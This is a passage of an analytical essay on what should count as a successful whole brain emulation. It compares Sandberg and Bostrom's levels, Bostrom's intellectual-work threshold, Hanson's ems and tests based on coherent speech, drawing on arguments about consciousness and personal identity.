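Sandberg and Bostrom also require a level 3 model to have "generically correct causal micro-dynamics", which means that its small parts must affect one another in the way that is typical of the species. This is why the model can be called an emulation, which they define as a copy of a system's inner workings. They add that a level 3 model with fine enough resolution would also reach some or all of the higher levels if the mind supervenes on the physical, that is, if two brains cannot differ mentally without also differing physically.

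However, sleep waves are poor evidence that the micro-dynamics are right, because many different mixtures of ion channels and synaptic strengths can produce similar activity. Suppose a modeller gave every synapse of a certain type the average strength for that type. The network might still sleep and wake, since those states could depend only on a rough balance of excitation and inhibition, but it would lose whatever the person had stored in the differences between synapses of that type.

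The roadmap also contains a stricter test. In explaining the term, Sandberg and Bostrom write that people regard an emulation as successful if it produces the same outward behaviour and results as the original. A model that only sleeps and wakes fails this test. Simulations have already produced sleep-like states, so a reader who relies on the name of level 3 could conclude that emulation has begun, even though such states alone don't meet this test.

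The intellectual-work threshold does not coincide with any level. Imagine a model of the bookkeeper's brain that keeps accounts and explains its corrections, but can't learn to swim or remember a new client the next day. It does a substantial share of the original's intellectual work, yet it fails level 4, which requires the full range of human behaviour and learning. A model with a newborn's brain, by contrast, could have the full human capacity to learn and still do no intellectual work for years. (Bostrom later gave infant-like emulations a grade of their own.)

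Like the threshold, level 5 compares a model with one particular person. But it also requires the model to have most of that person's memories, and a model without the bookkeeper's childhood memories could still do the accounts. Level 5 also requires the model's activity to be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's, but a crude model could meet that condition without being much like anyone. Level 5 therefore relies mainly on the condition about memories and skills to ensure that the model resembles the person.

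The scale also has no clear place for emulations of people with brain injuries, because level 5 concerns a "fully functioning" brain. An accurate emulation of someone who already had severe amnesia would match the original but fail level 4, because it could not learn as people typically do.

Zanichelli and colleagues avoid some of these problems by rating a model's outputs on four scales: the complexity of its behaviour, its personality traits, how well it copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and how long its learning can continue, from seconds to years. The forgetful bookkeeper would score well on behaviour and badly on learning, which describes it better than saying it failed level 4. But Zanichelli and colleagues do not set a pass mark on these scales for their minimal brain emulation, so the ratings alone are not enough to tell whether a model is an emulation.

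### Holding a job and convincing acquaintances

Level 6a has two tests. In the first, the emulation must perform all the tasks of some normally human job. It doesn't have to resemble anyone in particular, so a species-generic emulation could pass after enough training. The second is a personalised Turing test. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In the personalised version, the judges know the person whose brain was emulated, and the emulation passes if they can't tell its responses from that person's.

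Sandberg and Bostrom call levels 6a, 6b and 6c poorly understood and hard to turn into something measurable. They include these levels because of the philosophical interest in emulation, but mainly examine levels 1 to 5. They say it is unclear how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would guarantee them.

The difficulties with 6a are mostly social. Jobs vary greatly in what they demand, so an emulation that could work as a night watchman might fail as a surgeon. The emulation must also be accepted in its role, which depends on employers, customers and the law. It might do everything an auditor does while the law still required a licensed human to sign the accounts. And if ordinary software took over all bookkeeping, bookkeeping would no longer be a normally human job, so an unchanged emulation of a bookkeeper could stop meeting 6a.

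*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) shows how one might run a personalised Turing test, using a language model in place of an emulation. Twenty friends and colleagues of one author chatted with both the author and a language model that drew on ten years of the author's messages. They picked the real author in 13 of the 20 rounds. Guessing would give 10 on average, and would miss 10 by three or more about a quarter of the time.

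This does not show that the judges were unable to tell the difference. A tester would need about 200 rounds to have an 80% chance of exposing a copy that judges can identify 60% of the time. The result also depends on who judges. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seven friends of a volunteer and five strangers ranked answers by how likely the volunteer was to have given them. The friends put the volunteer's real answers first more often than those of any model, but the strangers did not. In *IMPersona* (2025), which also tested imitations of particular individuals, the best model passed 44% of the time, though even a perfect score would not have made any of these language models an emulation.

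The questions matter as much as the judges. Wellyanto and colleagues give the players a set topic, partly to stop anyone from asking what birthday present they gave the other person last year. This improves the game, but a test of an emulation needs such questions because they test the memories that level 5 requires.

A destructive scan would also leave no living original for the judges to talk to. The person could answer a long list of questions before the scan, and friends could later compare those answers with the emulation's. If the emulation remembered the session, it might repeat what the person had said, although that would be evidence of a preserved memory.

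Level 6a has nevertheless been used as a definition of emulation. In a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser asked Randal Koene, a participant in the 2007 workshop, how detailed a human emulation would need to be. Muehlhauser specified that by whole brain emulation he meant level 6a, to set aside questions of consciousness and personal identity.

Koene neither adopted nor rejected this definition. He objected to basing the questions on the 2008 report because, in his view, it did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its input and output signals. He said this problem immediately raises the question of what a satisfactory emulation is. He compared emulation to digital audio, which never reproduces a sound with infinite precision but captures what people are interested in.

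Muehlhauser's definition works only for humans, because it depends on having a job. In asking Koene when scientists would successfully emulate a fruit fly, he let Koene choose how to interpret "successfully."

### Whether a successful emulation must be conscious

The levels up to and including 6a depend on empirical assumptions, such as scale separation and the assumption that a computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom think these levels don't require any strong metaphysical assumptions. Assuming physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, is convenient but not necessary, because some non-physicalist theories would also allow an emulation to have a mind.

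Level 6b assumes multiple realizability, the idea that quite different physical systems can have the same mental state. Level 6c also needs a theory of what makes someone the same person over time. The roadmap uses "person emulation" in two senses, which can obscure where these assumptions enter. Early on, the term means an emulation that produces the experience of one particular mind, but in the list of levels it is another name for 6a, which does not require any experience.

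According to Sandberg and Bostrom, enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. Such success would show that a computer can have a person's abilities. But someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious could watch an emulation reason and talk, and conclude that neither requires consciousness.

Whether success should include consciousness depends partly on what the emulation is for. An employer who uses an emulation to do accounting needs the accounts to be right. A person who hopes to live on as an upload has much more at stake. Chalmers argues that without consciousness, the upload would at best have a zombie-like existence with greatly diminished meaning and value.

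Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious. He argues for this by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so if she said at the start that she was conscious, she goes on saying so. Her consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade away or remain.

If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a small part of one, could end a rich conscious life, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she would at some stage see only in black and white, for example, while describing colours as usual and noticing nothing wrong. Chalmers also finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so deeply out of touch with her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would most likely last through the replacement of every neuron.

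The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied that nobody knows what it would take to build such devices. He repeated the objection that simulating something does not reproduce it, and added that real neurons grow, form synapses and release chemicals, which not every material can do. John Danaher examined his reply for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

Danaher rejects some of Pigliucci's other arguments but thinks he has a point here. Copying everything in the brain would merely produce another biological brain, while leaving anything out risks losing something that consciousness needs. Engineers cannot check for consciousness the way they check an artificial heart, where they can observe everything they need to know about its function from outside.

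Chalmers explicitly assumes that perfect functional copies are possible and asks what would follow, so this objection does not refute him. It does limit what his argument can establish about an actual emulation, because someone would first have to show that the model's simplified neurons preserved every function that matters. His argument also moves from devices that replace neurons to a program running on a computer. Under the theory that Kanai and Ma defend, two systems can behave and describe themselves identically but differ in consciousness if the relevant inner structure differs. If that theory is correct, nothing a model did in a job or said in a conversation could establish that it had reached level 6b.

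Chalmers agrees that there is no "consciousness meter". He expects most people to stop doubting that uploads are conscious once they have friends and relatives who have been partly uploaded and behave normally. That prediction may be right, but he accepts that it is logically possible for these people to be mistaken.

### Whether the original person must survive

Sandberg and Bostrom say that even a one-to-one material copy of the brain would apparently meet every criterion except possibly the one for level 6c, so reaching that level is not a matter of greater accuracy.

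Chalmers presents an argument on each side. Suppose a scan creates a digital Dave and leaves the biological Dave unharmed. It is natural to say that the biological man is Dave and the digital one is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the biological man could turn the copy into Dave, so a destructive scan seems to kill Dave.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with digital parts each month. He is surely still Dave after the first month, and no later month seems different in principle, so the fully digital system after 100 months should be Dave as well. If the surgeons did the whole replacement in hours, then minutes, then seconds, the process would approach instant destructive uploading, so that looks like survival too.

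The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must fail. An optimist can say that Dave divides in the first case and survives in both successors. A pessimist can say that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement preserve his identity. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading.

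Pigliucci regards destructive uploading as suicide, for the same reason as in the first argument. Danaher objects that Chalmers had already made this argument and that Pigliucci does not answer the argument about gradual replacement. Wiley and Koene argue that gradual replacement and scanning followed by copying are equivalent as ways of preserving identity. If so, anyone who would trust gradual replacement should also trust scanning and copying. But someone who is certain that a copy is not the original could take the equivalence as a reason to distrust both.

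Shores (2011) raises a different objection in *Misbehaving Machines*. He argues that neural noise includes rare, extreme events with lasting effects, so a perfect copy might drift from the original until it became an entirely different person. But the original is subject to the same noise, and two runs can diverge and still both be genuine continuations, as in the rat model. Level 6c concerns whether the person who entered the scanner lives on, which does not require two successors to stay alike.

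Opinion surveys show that the question is open. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people involved in biostasis, the long-term preservation of humans in the hope of reviving them. Of these respondents, whose field attracts optimists, 73% at least leaned towards considering an optimal emulation of themselves genuine revival, and 23% leaned against.

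Philosophers are more evenly divided about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of philosophers considered this death and 35% considered it survival. In an earlier survey that Chalmers reports, 67% of those with a psychological theory of identity chose survival, while 70% of those with a biological theory chose death. They were all considering the same perfect duplicate, so better data about the copy would not have resolved their disagreement.

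If identity is partly social, success at 6a might help to settle 6c. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, connect uploading with the social construction of identity. On such a view, if an emulation's family, employer and bank all treated it as the person they had known, that would count towards its being that person. Someone with a biological theory of identity could reply that they were all mistaken.

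Asking the emulation would not help either. A respondent to the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. A faithful emulation of someone with philosophical reservations would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on.

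## The threshold of intellectual work

Six years after the roadmap, its co-author Nick Bostrom gave a much shorter account of when a model becomes an emulation. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) discusses whole brain emulation as one of several ways in which machines might come to think far better than people. For that purpose, an emulation has to be able to think, and it matters little whether it is a continuation of anyone. Bostrom therefore requires the model only to capture enough of the brain's computational function "to perform intellectual work", not to predict exactly how the original brain would have responded.

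He concludes that much of the brain's biological detail is irrelevant. The level of detail he finds most plausible is close to what the 2007 workshop favoured, with neurons and their connections modelled individually and neurotransmitters modelled only as concentrations.

An emulation also doesn't need to do most of what a body does, because the threshold covers only intellectual work. Bostrom thinks the technology of 2014 could already provide simple input and output channels that would allow useful thinking and communication, though they would be far more limited than human senses and muscles. An emulated bookkeeper would mainly need to read documents and write replies. An emulated surgeon could study a patient's scans and recommend an operation but might be unable to perform it. The phrase "intellectual work" leaves several things unclear, including how much of the operation itself would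 count.

### Three grades of emulation

Bostrom distinguishes three grades of success according to how much of the brain's information processing survives the copying.

A high-fidelity emulation has all the knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the original. Suppose a bookkeeper is scanned when she is halfway through the March accounts. Her high-fidelity emulation could finish them and would remember which client always pays late. It would also refuse that client's request to hide some income if she would have refused.

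A distorted emulation is significantly non-human in some of its dispositions but can do most of the same intellectual labour. It would finish a set of monthly accounts, but it might never get bored, or it might keep checking one column all night unless someone stopped it. Linssen and Koene describe one way such minds could arise, warning that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including new ones caused by particular design decisions.

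A generic emulation is more like an infant. It lacks the skills and memories of the adult whose brain was scanned, but it can learn most of what a normal human can. It would start with no knowledge of accounting, but after a long upbringing it might keep accounts, or teach history instead. A scan might produce something like this if it recovered the brain's general layout but lost the strengths of individual synapses. This is a guess, because an adult's brain is wired differently from an infant's and might not learn in the same way. Bostrom adds that a generic emulation could also be distorted.

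The grades can't be ranked in a simple order. A model with fixed synapses could be a distorted emulation but not a generic one, because a generic emulation has to keep learning for years. Getting plasticity right for that long could be harder than preserving the information already stored in the synapses.

Bostrom thinks the first emulation will quite probably be of a lower grade, because engineers would probably get things to work imperfectly before they got them to work perfectly. This is a generalisation about technology, but it suits a model with billions of values that could each be slightly wrong. He also describes a scenario in which the stage of half-working minds would be short. Modellers might have excellent scans and fast computers but neuron models that left the whole system as useless as a brain in a seizure. When they fixed the last flaw, the system might suddenly become coherent.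 The resulting mind could still be distorted, since a repair that stops seizures would not necessarily get the motives right.

### From suggestive dynamics to a substantial share

The intellectual-work threshold comes from an endnote in Bostrom's book, where he writes that a simulation must be accurate enough to perform "a substantial fraction of the intellectual work" of which the simulated brain was capable. In the main text, he does not specify how much intellectual work an emulation must do. On a literal reading of that text, a model that could only add two numbers would pass.

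The endnote contrasts an emulation with a simulation that has "biologically suggestive" small-scale dynamics and shows a substantial range of the activity typical of its species, such as slow-wave sleep or synapses that change with use. Bostrom says such a simulation could be a useful testbed for neuroscience, but he does not count it as a whole brain emulation.

This is a change from 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom gave almost the same description for level 3 and called it a functional brain emulation. The two texts might still be consistent, since the 2008 roadmap required small-scale dynamics that were generically correct and not only suggestive of biology. But sleep waves cannot show whether a model's dynamics are correct or only suggestive. Reconciling a year of accounts and explaining the discrepancies would be better evidence, because far fewer wrong synapse settings would allow a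 model to do that than to produce sleep waves.

The endnote does not fit the three grades exactly. A distorted emulation can do most of the original's intellectual labour, which suggests more than half. The endnote's "substantial fraction" could be less than half, so a model that did 30% of the work might count as an emulation without belonging to any grade. Bostrom also counts a generic emulation as an emulation, although it can do none of the adult's work on its first day. The ability to do the work must therefore include the ability to learn it, as Bostrom allows in his rule of thumb about verbal thought.

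### Measuring the share

To calculate a share, someone has to list the tasks, give each one a weight and decide when the model has done it well enough. If the weights add up to 1, the share is

*S* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *w* is the weight of a task, and *a* is 1 if the model does that task well enough and 0 otherwise. The model passes if *S* reaches some agreed minimum. Bostrom doesn't specify the weights or the minimum.

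The following figures are invented for illustration. They describe a bookkeeper's 40-hour week and a distorted emulation that handles numbers well but cannot work out what people are trying to achieve. The value of each task is what the business owner would pay for it.

| Task | Hours per week | Value per week | Can the emulation do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 20 | $400 | Yes |
| Matching the books to bank statements | 8 | $200 | Yes |
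| Tracing and explaining errors | 6 | $600 | No |
| Advising the owner | 6 | $800 | No |
| Total | 40 | $2,000 | |

The emulation does 28 of the 40 hours of work, or 70%, but that work is worth $600 of the $2,000 total, or 30%. If the minimum share is one half, the emulation passes when work is weighted by hours and fails when it is weighted by value.

Neither set of weights is clearly right. Weighting tasks by hours reflects how the brain was used, but most of the score then comes from routine work. Weighting by price puts more emphasis on the tasks for which people most need a skilled person, but prices change for reasons unrelated to the model. If ordinary software began entering invoices for almost nothing, the emulation's share by value would fall towards 12.5%, even though its abilities had not changed.

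Wages also leave out unpaid thinking, such as following the plot of a novel or working out why a friend is upset. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so a model that did the bookkeeper's whole job but could think about nothing else would cover about 36% of her waking hours.

Bostrom's wording is broader still, because it refers to the work that the brain was capable of, including work it never did. The bookkeeper might have made a good tax lawyer, but her timesheets would not show that. A tester would probably have to test a varied sample of what she could do just before the scan, at work and outside it, and add a few things that she could have learned in a reasonable time.

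This wording has the advantage of comparing each emulation with its own original. An emulation of a leading mathematician that had lost all mathematical ability could fail, even if it did bookkeeping perfectly. An accurate emulation of someone with severe dementia could pass while doing very little, which avoids the 2008 scale's problem with injured brains. The comparison is undefined only when the original could do no intellectual work at all, as with a brain in an irreversible coma, because the share would then be zero divided by zero.

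According to Bostrom, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that can perform around 80% of jobs at least as well as humans do. This definition is more exact because it gives both a fraction and a standard of quality, but the fraction is of all jobs in the economy. No single person can do 80% of all jobs, so even a perfect emulation of the bookkeeper would fall far short of Nilsson's standard until it, or copies of it, had learned a great many other occupations.

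### Quality, training and help

The answer in the table's last column depends on how good the work has to be. Suppose the bookkeeper mistyped one invoice in 200 and her emulation mistypes one in 50. If the emulation must do as well as she did, it fails at entering invoices, and its share by hours drops from 70% to 20%. Partial credit would make the drop smaller, but a model that got 60% of the way through every task would then have a share of 60% without finishing any of them, and the owner might not be able to use any of its accounts.

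Doing the work well is also different from matching the original person. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the degree to which an emulation corresponds to the real person, faults included. They would expect an emulation of someone with dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with numbers, to have the same difficulty. An emulation that was good at arithmetic would be a poorer match, but this would not count against it under the intellectual-work threshold, which only sets a minimum.

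A reasonable test would allow some training. The bookkeeper would need a few weeks to learn the habits of a new firm, and her emulation would also have to get used to having a camera and a text window instead of a body. With unlimited training, passing the test would show little about the scan, because a badly damaged copy of a brain or a quite different kind of learning system might also learn bookkeeping from scratch. One sensible limit is the amount of training the original would have needed in the same circumstances. For a generic emulation the limit is much higher, perhaps the two decades or so that a person takes to grow up and learn an occupation.

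Help that the emulation receives also has to be counted. If a colleague spends 12 hours a week checking and correcting the emulation's 28 hours of work, its net contribution is 16 hours, or 40% of the week, and it no longer passes when measured by hours. The original also used accounting software and asked colleagues about unusual cases, so a fair comparison would give the emulation the same tools and colleagues, and would not credit it with the calculations that the software does.

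A group that built a promising model could probably find some version of "substantial share" that the model met, because there are so many choices to make. Requiring the group to publish its tasks, weights and minimum before running the model would make this harder. A model that passed under several reasonable sets of weights would have a much better claim to be an emulation than one that passed under only one.

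### Hanson's emulated workers

Robin Hanson also judges emulations largely by their ability to work, but he expects them to resemble their originals more closely. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which brain emulations, or "ems", do most of the work. He defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular person's brain and shares that person's mental habits and styles. To make one, engineers would model the whole brain cell by cell, and the model's output signals would have to be usefully close to the original's when given the same inputs.

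In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson argues that if the scan and the models of each type of cell are good enough, the whole model must have the same input-output behaviour as the original brain. Given artificial eyes, ears and hands, it could do tasks as well as the original. He expects the right answers because the parts are right, so he does not accept just any machine that gives them, such as a giant lookup table.

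The weak point of Hanson's definition is the phrase "good enough". An error too small to notice in a single cell could matter when every cell shares it, so engineers could not be sure their cell models were good enough until they had run the whole brain and seen what it could do. The definition therefore depends on much the same evidence as Bostrom's.

In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the cell models need not be perfect. His example is the artificial ear, which some 200,000 people had at the time. Artificial ears do not simulate the ear's physics in detail or reproduce its responses exactly, and someone with one artificial ear and one natural ear could probably tell them apart. They are still close enough to perform most of the same practical functions. He extends the argument to the brain, in effect by assuming scale separation.

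The analogy shows that an imperfect replacement can be useful, but an ear is an easier case than a brain. An artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain, which can learn to interpret them even though they differ from the ones it used to receive. If every part of a brain is artificial, no healthy part remains to correct for the others. The model would have to adapt to its own errors, and its simulated plasticity might also be slightly wrong.

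Hanson's definition and Bostrom's threshold give the same result for a high-fidelity emulation but can give different results for lower grades. A distorted emulation that did the accounts but had none of the bookkeeper's usual habits could pass Bostrom's test and fail Hanson's. A generic emulation could do the same, because it wouldn't have any particular person's habits.

Bostrom and Hanson differ largely because they have different purposes. Bostrom wants to know when machines could think as well as people, and a strange mind could meet that standard. Hanson predicts how ems would behave using economics and other social sciences, which are based on studying humans. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans because they would inherit them from brains that evolved. If the first emulations were distorted,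 many of his predictions about their families, politics and careers would lose their basis, even if the emulations were excellent at their jobs.

### An hour's work in 42 days

Bostrom's criterion does not mention speed. Hanson uses the term "milli-em" for an em that runs at a thousandth of human speed. An hour's work takes a milli-em 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, and 40 hours of work without a break takes more than four and a half years. If it works eight-hour days and rests for the other 16 hours, as a person might, nearly 12 years pass between its Monday morning and its Friday evening.

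Doing some tasks this slowly is as bad as not doing them at all. Payroll has to be finished by payday, and a caller will not wait 83 minutes for an answer that would take a person five seconds. Other tasks keep their value. A mathematical proof that would take a person 100 hours to find would be just as valid if the emulation took 11 years to find it. The share of the original's work that the emulation can do therefore depends on whether the tester counts deadlines as part of the task.

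Deadlines should arguably play no part in deciding whether a model is an emulation, because its speed depends on the computer as well as the model. On a machine a thousand times faster, the same program would go through the same steps and finish a thousand-hour task in an hour. It would be odd if the faster machine alone made the program an emulation. A milli-em can also work in simulated surroundings slowed to match, so that from its point of view the telephone rings at the normal rate. On this view, a tester should measure work in simulated hours and report the speed separately.

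A very slow emulation would be hard to test. Testers would have to wait a thousand years to see whether a milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, could learn a trade in a simulated year. They could show in about six weeks that it had done one hour of competent work. That would be impressive, but it would be little evidence that the emulation could do a substantial share of what a human brain can do.

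Running an em slowly need not make its work more expensive. Hanson estimates that an em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. Suppose the hardware for an em at human speed costs $10 an hour. A milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of that speed, would cost one cent per real hour but still $10 per simulated hour. A thousand milli-ems together could enter as many invoices as one em at human speed, for the same price. They could not divide a difficult argument this way, because each step depends on the one before it.

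Hanson does not expect slow ems to do much of the work. In his scenario, the typical working em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, and very slow speeds are mainly a cheap form of retirement. He makes an exception for inherently slow jobs, suggesting in the interview with io9 that ems in charge of supertankers could be slow.

### The price of a success

Bostrom's criterion also leaves out cost. Hanson includes it in his definition of the age of em, though not in his definition of an em. He told Horgan that the age begins when ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs.

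The two events could be decades apart. Suppose the first successful emulation costs $1 million per simulated hour, it has to cost $10 to compete with people, and the price of computing halves every two years. The price has to fall by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 17 halvings, or roughly 33 years. Throughout that time, the emulation would meet Bostrom's standard but be worth running only for very unusual work.

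Hanson told io9 that where computers are plentiful, an em's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus its training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get ems to compete for that kind of job. If training one emulated accountant costs $1 million and there are a million copies, training adds one dollar to the cost of each. An emulation that learned very slowly could therefore be a bargain for employers, although its long training would make it weaker evidence that the scan had preserved anyone's skills.

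A modeller with a fixed budget can run a cruder model faster or a more accurate one more slowly. Linssen and Koene note that halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computation. Shorter steps are usually more accurate, up to a point. Requiring human speed for success would therefore push modellers towards the cruder model, which is more likely to be distorted. This is a further reason to keep speed out of the definition and report it alongside the result.

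### Alien minds

One objection is that the threshold is too low. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes among the less faithful copies some that can do some human tasks but are otherwise alien. Many people would hesitate to call such a copy an emulation of anyone. If the bookkeeper had paid for the scan so that she could go on seeing her children, and the resulting copy did accounting tirelessly but had no interest in the children, her family would not consider it a success.

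A defender can reply that the threshold was never meant to show that a person had survived or that a mind was humanlike. The word "distorted" indicates that the mind may not be humanlike, and people who care about resemblance can insist on a high-fidelity emulation. The alien mind must also run on dynamics copied from the brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* excludes AI models from brain simulators because they lack such dynamics, comparing them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers.

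The boundary between a whole brain emulation and a neuromorphic AI is not sharp. Bostrom expects that work on emulation might lead to neuromorphic AI, which would combine some of the brain's computational principles with synthetic methods. Suppose engineers repair a distorted emulation by retraining a few regions and replacing one that never worked properly. After enough repairs like these, the emulation has become a neuromorphic AI, but no single repair marks the change. The share of intellectual work the system can do does not show where the change happens, because that share may rise with every repair.

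The objection is more serious when it concerns values, which Bostrom mentions only in describing the high-fidelity grade. Suppose that the emulation can do every task in the bookkeeper's week but no longer minds making a false entry. A client might ask for a false entry only once in five years, and refusing takes a minute, so her honesty has almost no weight if tasks are weighted by hours. If they are weighted by value, it could outweigh everything else in the table, but only if whoever set the weights thought to include it. An employer who learned that an emulation had passed the threshold would know that it could do the job but would have no good reason to trust it as people had trusted the bookkeeper.

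### Models that do no intellectual work

The opposite objection is that the threshold is too high, since it excludes models of great scientific value. A model of a sleeping brain might help researchers understand epilepsy or choose which drugs to try, even though it would do no intellectual work. Its builders might also have copied the brain's wiring far more carefully than the builders of a distorted emulation that could do arithmetic.

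Bostrom already replies to this in the endnote, where he accepts that such a simulation could be useful. Calling a good simulation a simulation does not make it less useful. Researchers who want a label for careful structural work can use Zanichelli and colleagues' proposed term, "minimal brain emulation", which does not depend on any particular performance. The drawbacks of the stricter name are mostly practical. Researchers who had promised funders an emulation might have to admit, after many years, that they had built a very good simulation rather than an emulation.

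What we call a model matters more if people use the name to decide how to treat it. Bostrom says that a simulation below the threshold might come close to raising serious ethical issues. A model that could feel pain might be unable to do intellectual work such as accounting, so failing to meet the threshold would not justify ignoring what happened to it.

The threshold is harder to apply to animals. Bostrom compares a model with what its original could do, so a mouse emulation does not have to do human work. It could show its ability by learning a maze, remembering where it had found food and judging whether a noise meant danger. Testers could weight these tasks by the time mice spend on them, though not by wages. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, "intellectual work" has little meaning, and comparing the model's structure and responses directly with the worm's is more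 useful.

Bostrom also imagines that the first machine with human-level intelligence could be an enhanced emulation of a laboratory mouse or a macaque. Such a machine could do all the intellectual work of the original animal and much more. Judged by the threshold alone, it would be a complete success, although it might no longer work much like the animal's brain.

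## The rule of thumb about coherent verbal thought

As a rule of thumb, Bostrom suggests that a simulation of a human brain would count as a whole brain emulation only if it could "express coherent verbal thoughts or have the capacity to learn to do so". This rule and the threshold both come from endnote 26 to chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*. A tester can ask the model a question and see whether the answer makes sense, without the list of tasks, set of weights and agreed minimum needed to measure a share of intellectual work.

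The sentence states only a requirement, so a model could talk sensibly and still not be an emulation, and Bostrom hedges even the requirement with "we might say". The threshold compares each model with its own original, but the rule requires every model of a human brain to speak, even if the original person has lost the use of language.

### What the wording requires

Suppose the owner of a firm asks the emulated bookkeeper why the March total is wrong. To answer, the emulation has to turn sounds into words and use the grammar to work out what the owner wants to know. It has to keep the question in mind while it recalls the accounts and finds the discrepancy. Then it has to judge how much the owner already knows and produce a dozen words in the right order. A serious fault at any of these steps would probably spoil the answer.

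The brain uses several networks to do all this. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe a network in the left hemisphere that handles words and grammar. Other networks do arithmetic, solve new problems and work out what people are thinking. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, add that the language network constantly has to interact with the brain's knowledge and reasoning systems, because a speaker needs something to say. Unlike sleep waves, a sensible answer about the accounts therefore exercises several networks and the connections between them.

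Language still leaves much untested. A person with severe amnesia can hold a good conversation, so a model with fixed synapses might too. Conversation is also little evidence of whether the model could recognise a face or learn to swim.

The word "coherent" rules out a model that only produces speech sounds, strings real words together at random, or speaks fluent nonsense. People with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows damage towards the back of the left hemisphere, often speak at a normal rhythm and speed but make little sense, and a model could fail in the same way. Coherence doesn't require truth or good judgement, since people can defend false beliefs coherently. It also doesn't require the model to sound like its original, so a distorted emulation with very strange motives could pass.

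Bostrom doesn't say how much coherent talk is enough. A model could produce one five-word sentence by luck. An hour of conversation, in which the model refers back to what it said earlier and corrects its own mistakes, would be much harder to produce by accident. A conversation that long would also reveal if a model starts well but slowly drifts towards something like a seizure.

"Verbal" should include writing and signing. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language areas respond to spoken, written and signed language alike, so an emulation of a deaf person that signed its answers would use the same network as one that spoke them.

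The last clause, about learning, allows Bostrom's infant-like generic emulation to pass. Without that clause, a perfect emulation of a newborn would fail. But a tester can observe a capacity to learn only by waiting for the learning to happen.

### Input, output and time to learn

To ask the model questions, a tester could convert recorded speech into firing in the simulated auditory nerve, much as a cochlear implant does for a deaf person, or show written text to a simulated retina. Putting words directly into the language areas would avoid modeling the senses, but nobody knows in enough detail how those areas represent words.

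For output, the cleanest method is to let the brain model move a simulated tongue, lips and larynx, and to calculate the resulting sound. A model of the vocal tract contains no information about which sentences make sense, so any coherence in the speech must come from the brain model. Simulated fingers on a keyboard would work equally well, as long as no software corrected the text.

The alternative is to read the words from the simulated motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports how well this works in four living people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had speech that untrained listeners could not understand, and the fourth could not speak at all. In one experiment they attempted to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read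 them. Each word produced similar patterns of firing every time, but the patterns were weaker when the participant only imagined speaking. For one participant, a computer identified 98% of attempted words and 73% of words imagined as mouth movements, compared with about 14% expected from guessing.

Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. The usual measure of success is the word error rate,

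WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the three participants had error rates of 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words to choose from, the rates for two of them ranged from 26% to 54%. At 26%, a ten-word sentence such as "The March total is wrong because we paid Smith twice" would contain two or three errors, and a reader could probably still work out what it meant. At 54% it would contain five or six, and much of the meaning would come from the reader's guesses.

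A readout of this kind can show that a silent emulation is forming words it cannot speak. The participant who could not speak at all communicated only by eye movements, yet the electrodes picked up differences between imagined words. An emulation with a faulty simulated larynx might be in the same position. The method is more limited when the fault is in the brain's speech production areas. *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface* notes that decoders of attempted speech, which have reached about 78 words a minute, are unlikely to suit people with damage to these areas, as in some aphasia after a stroke.

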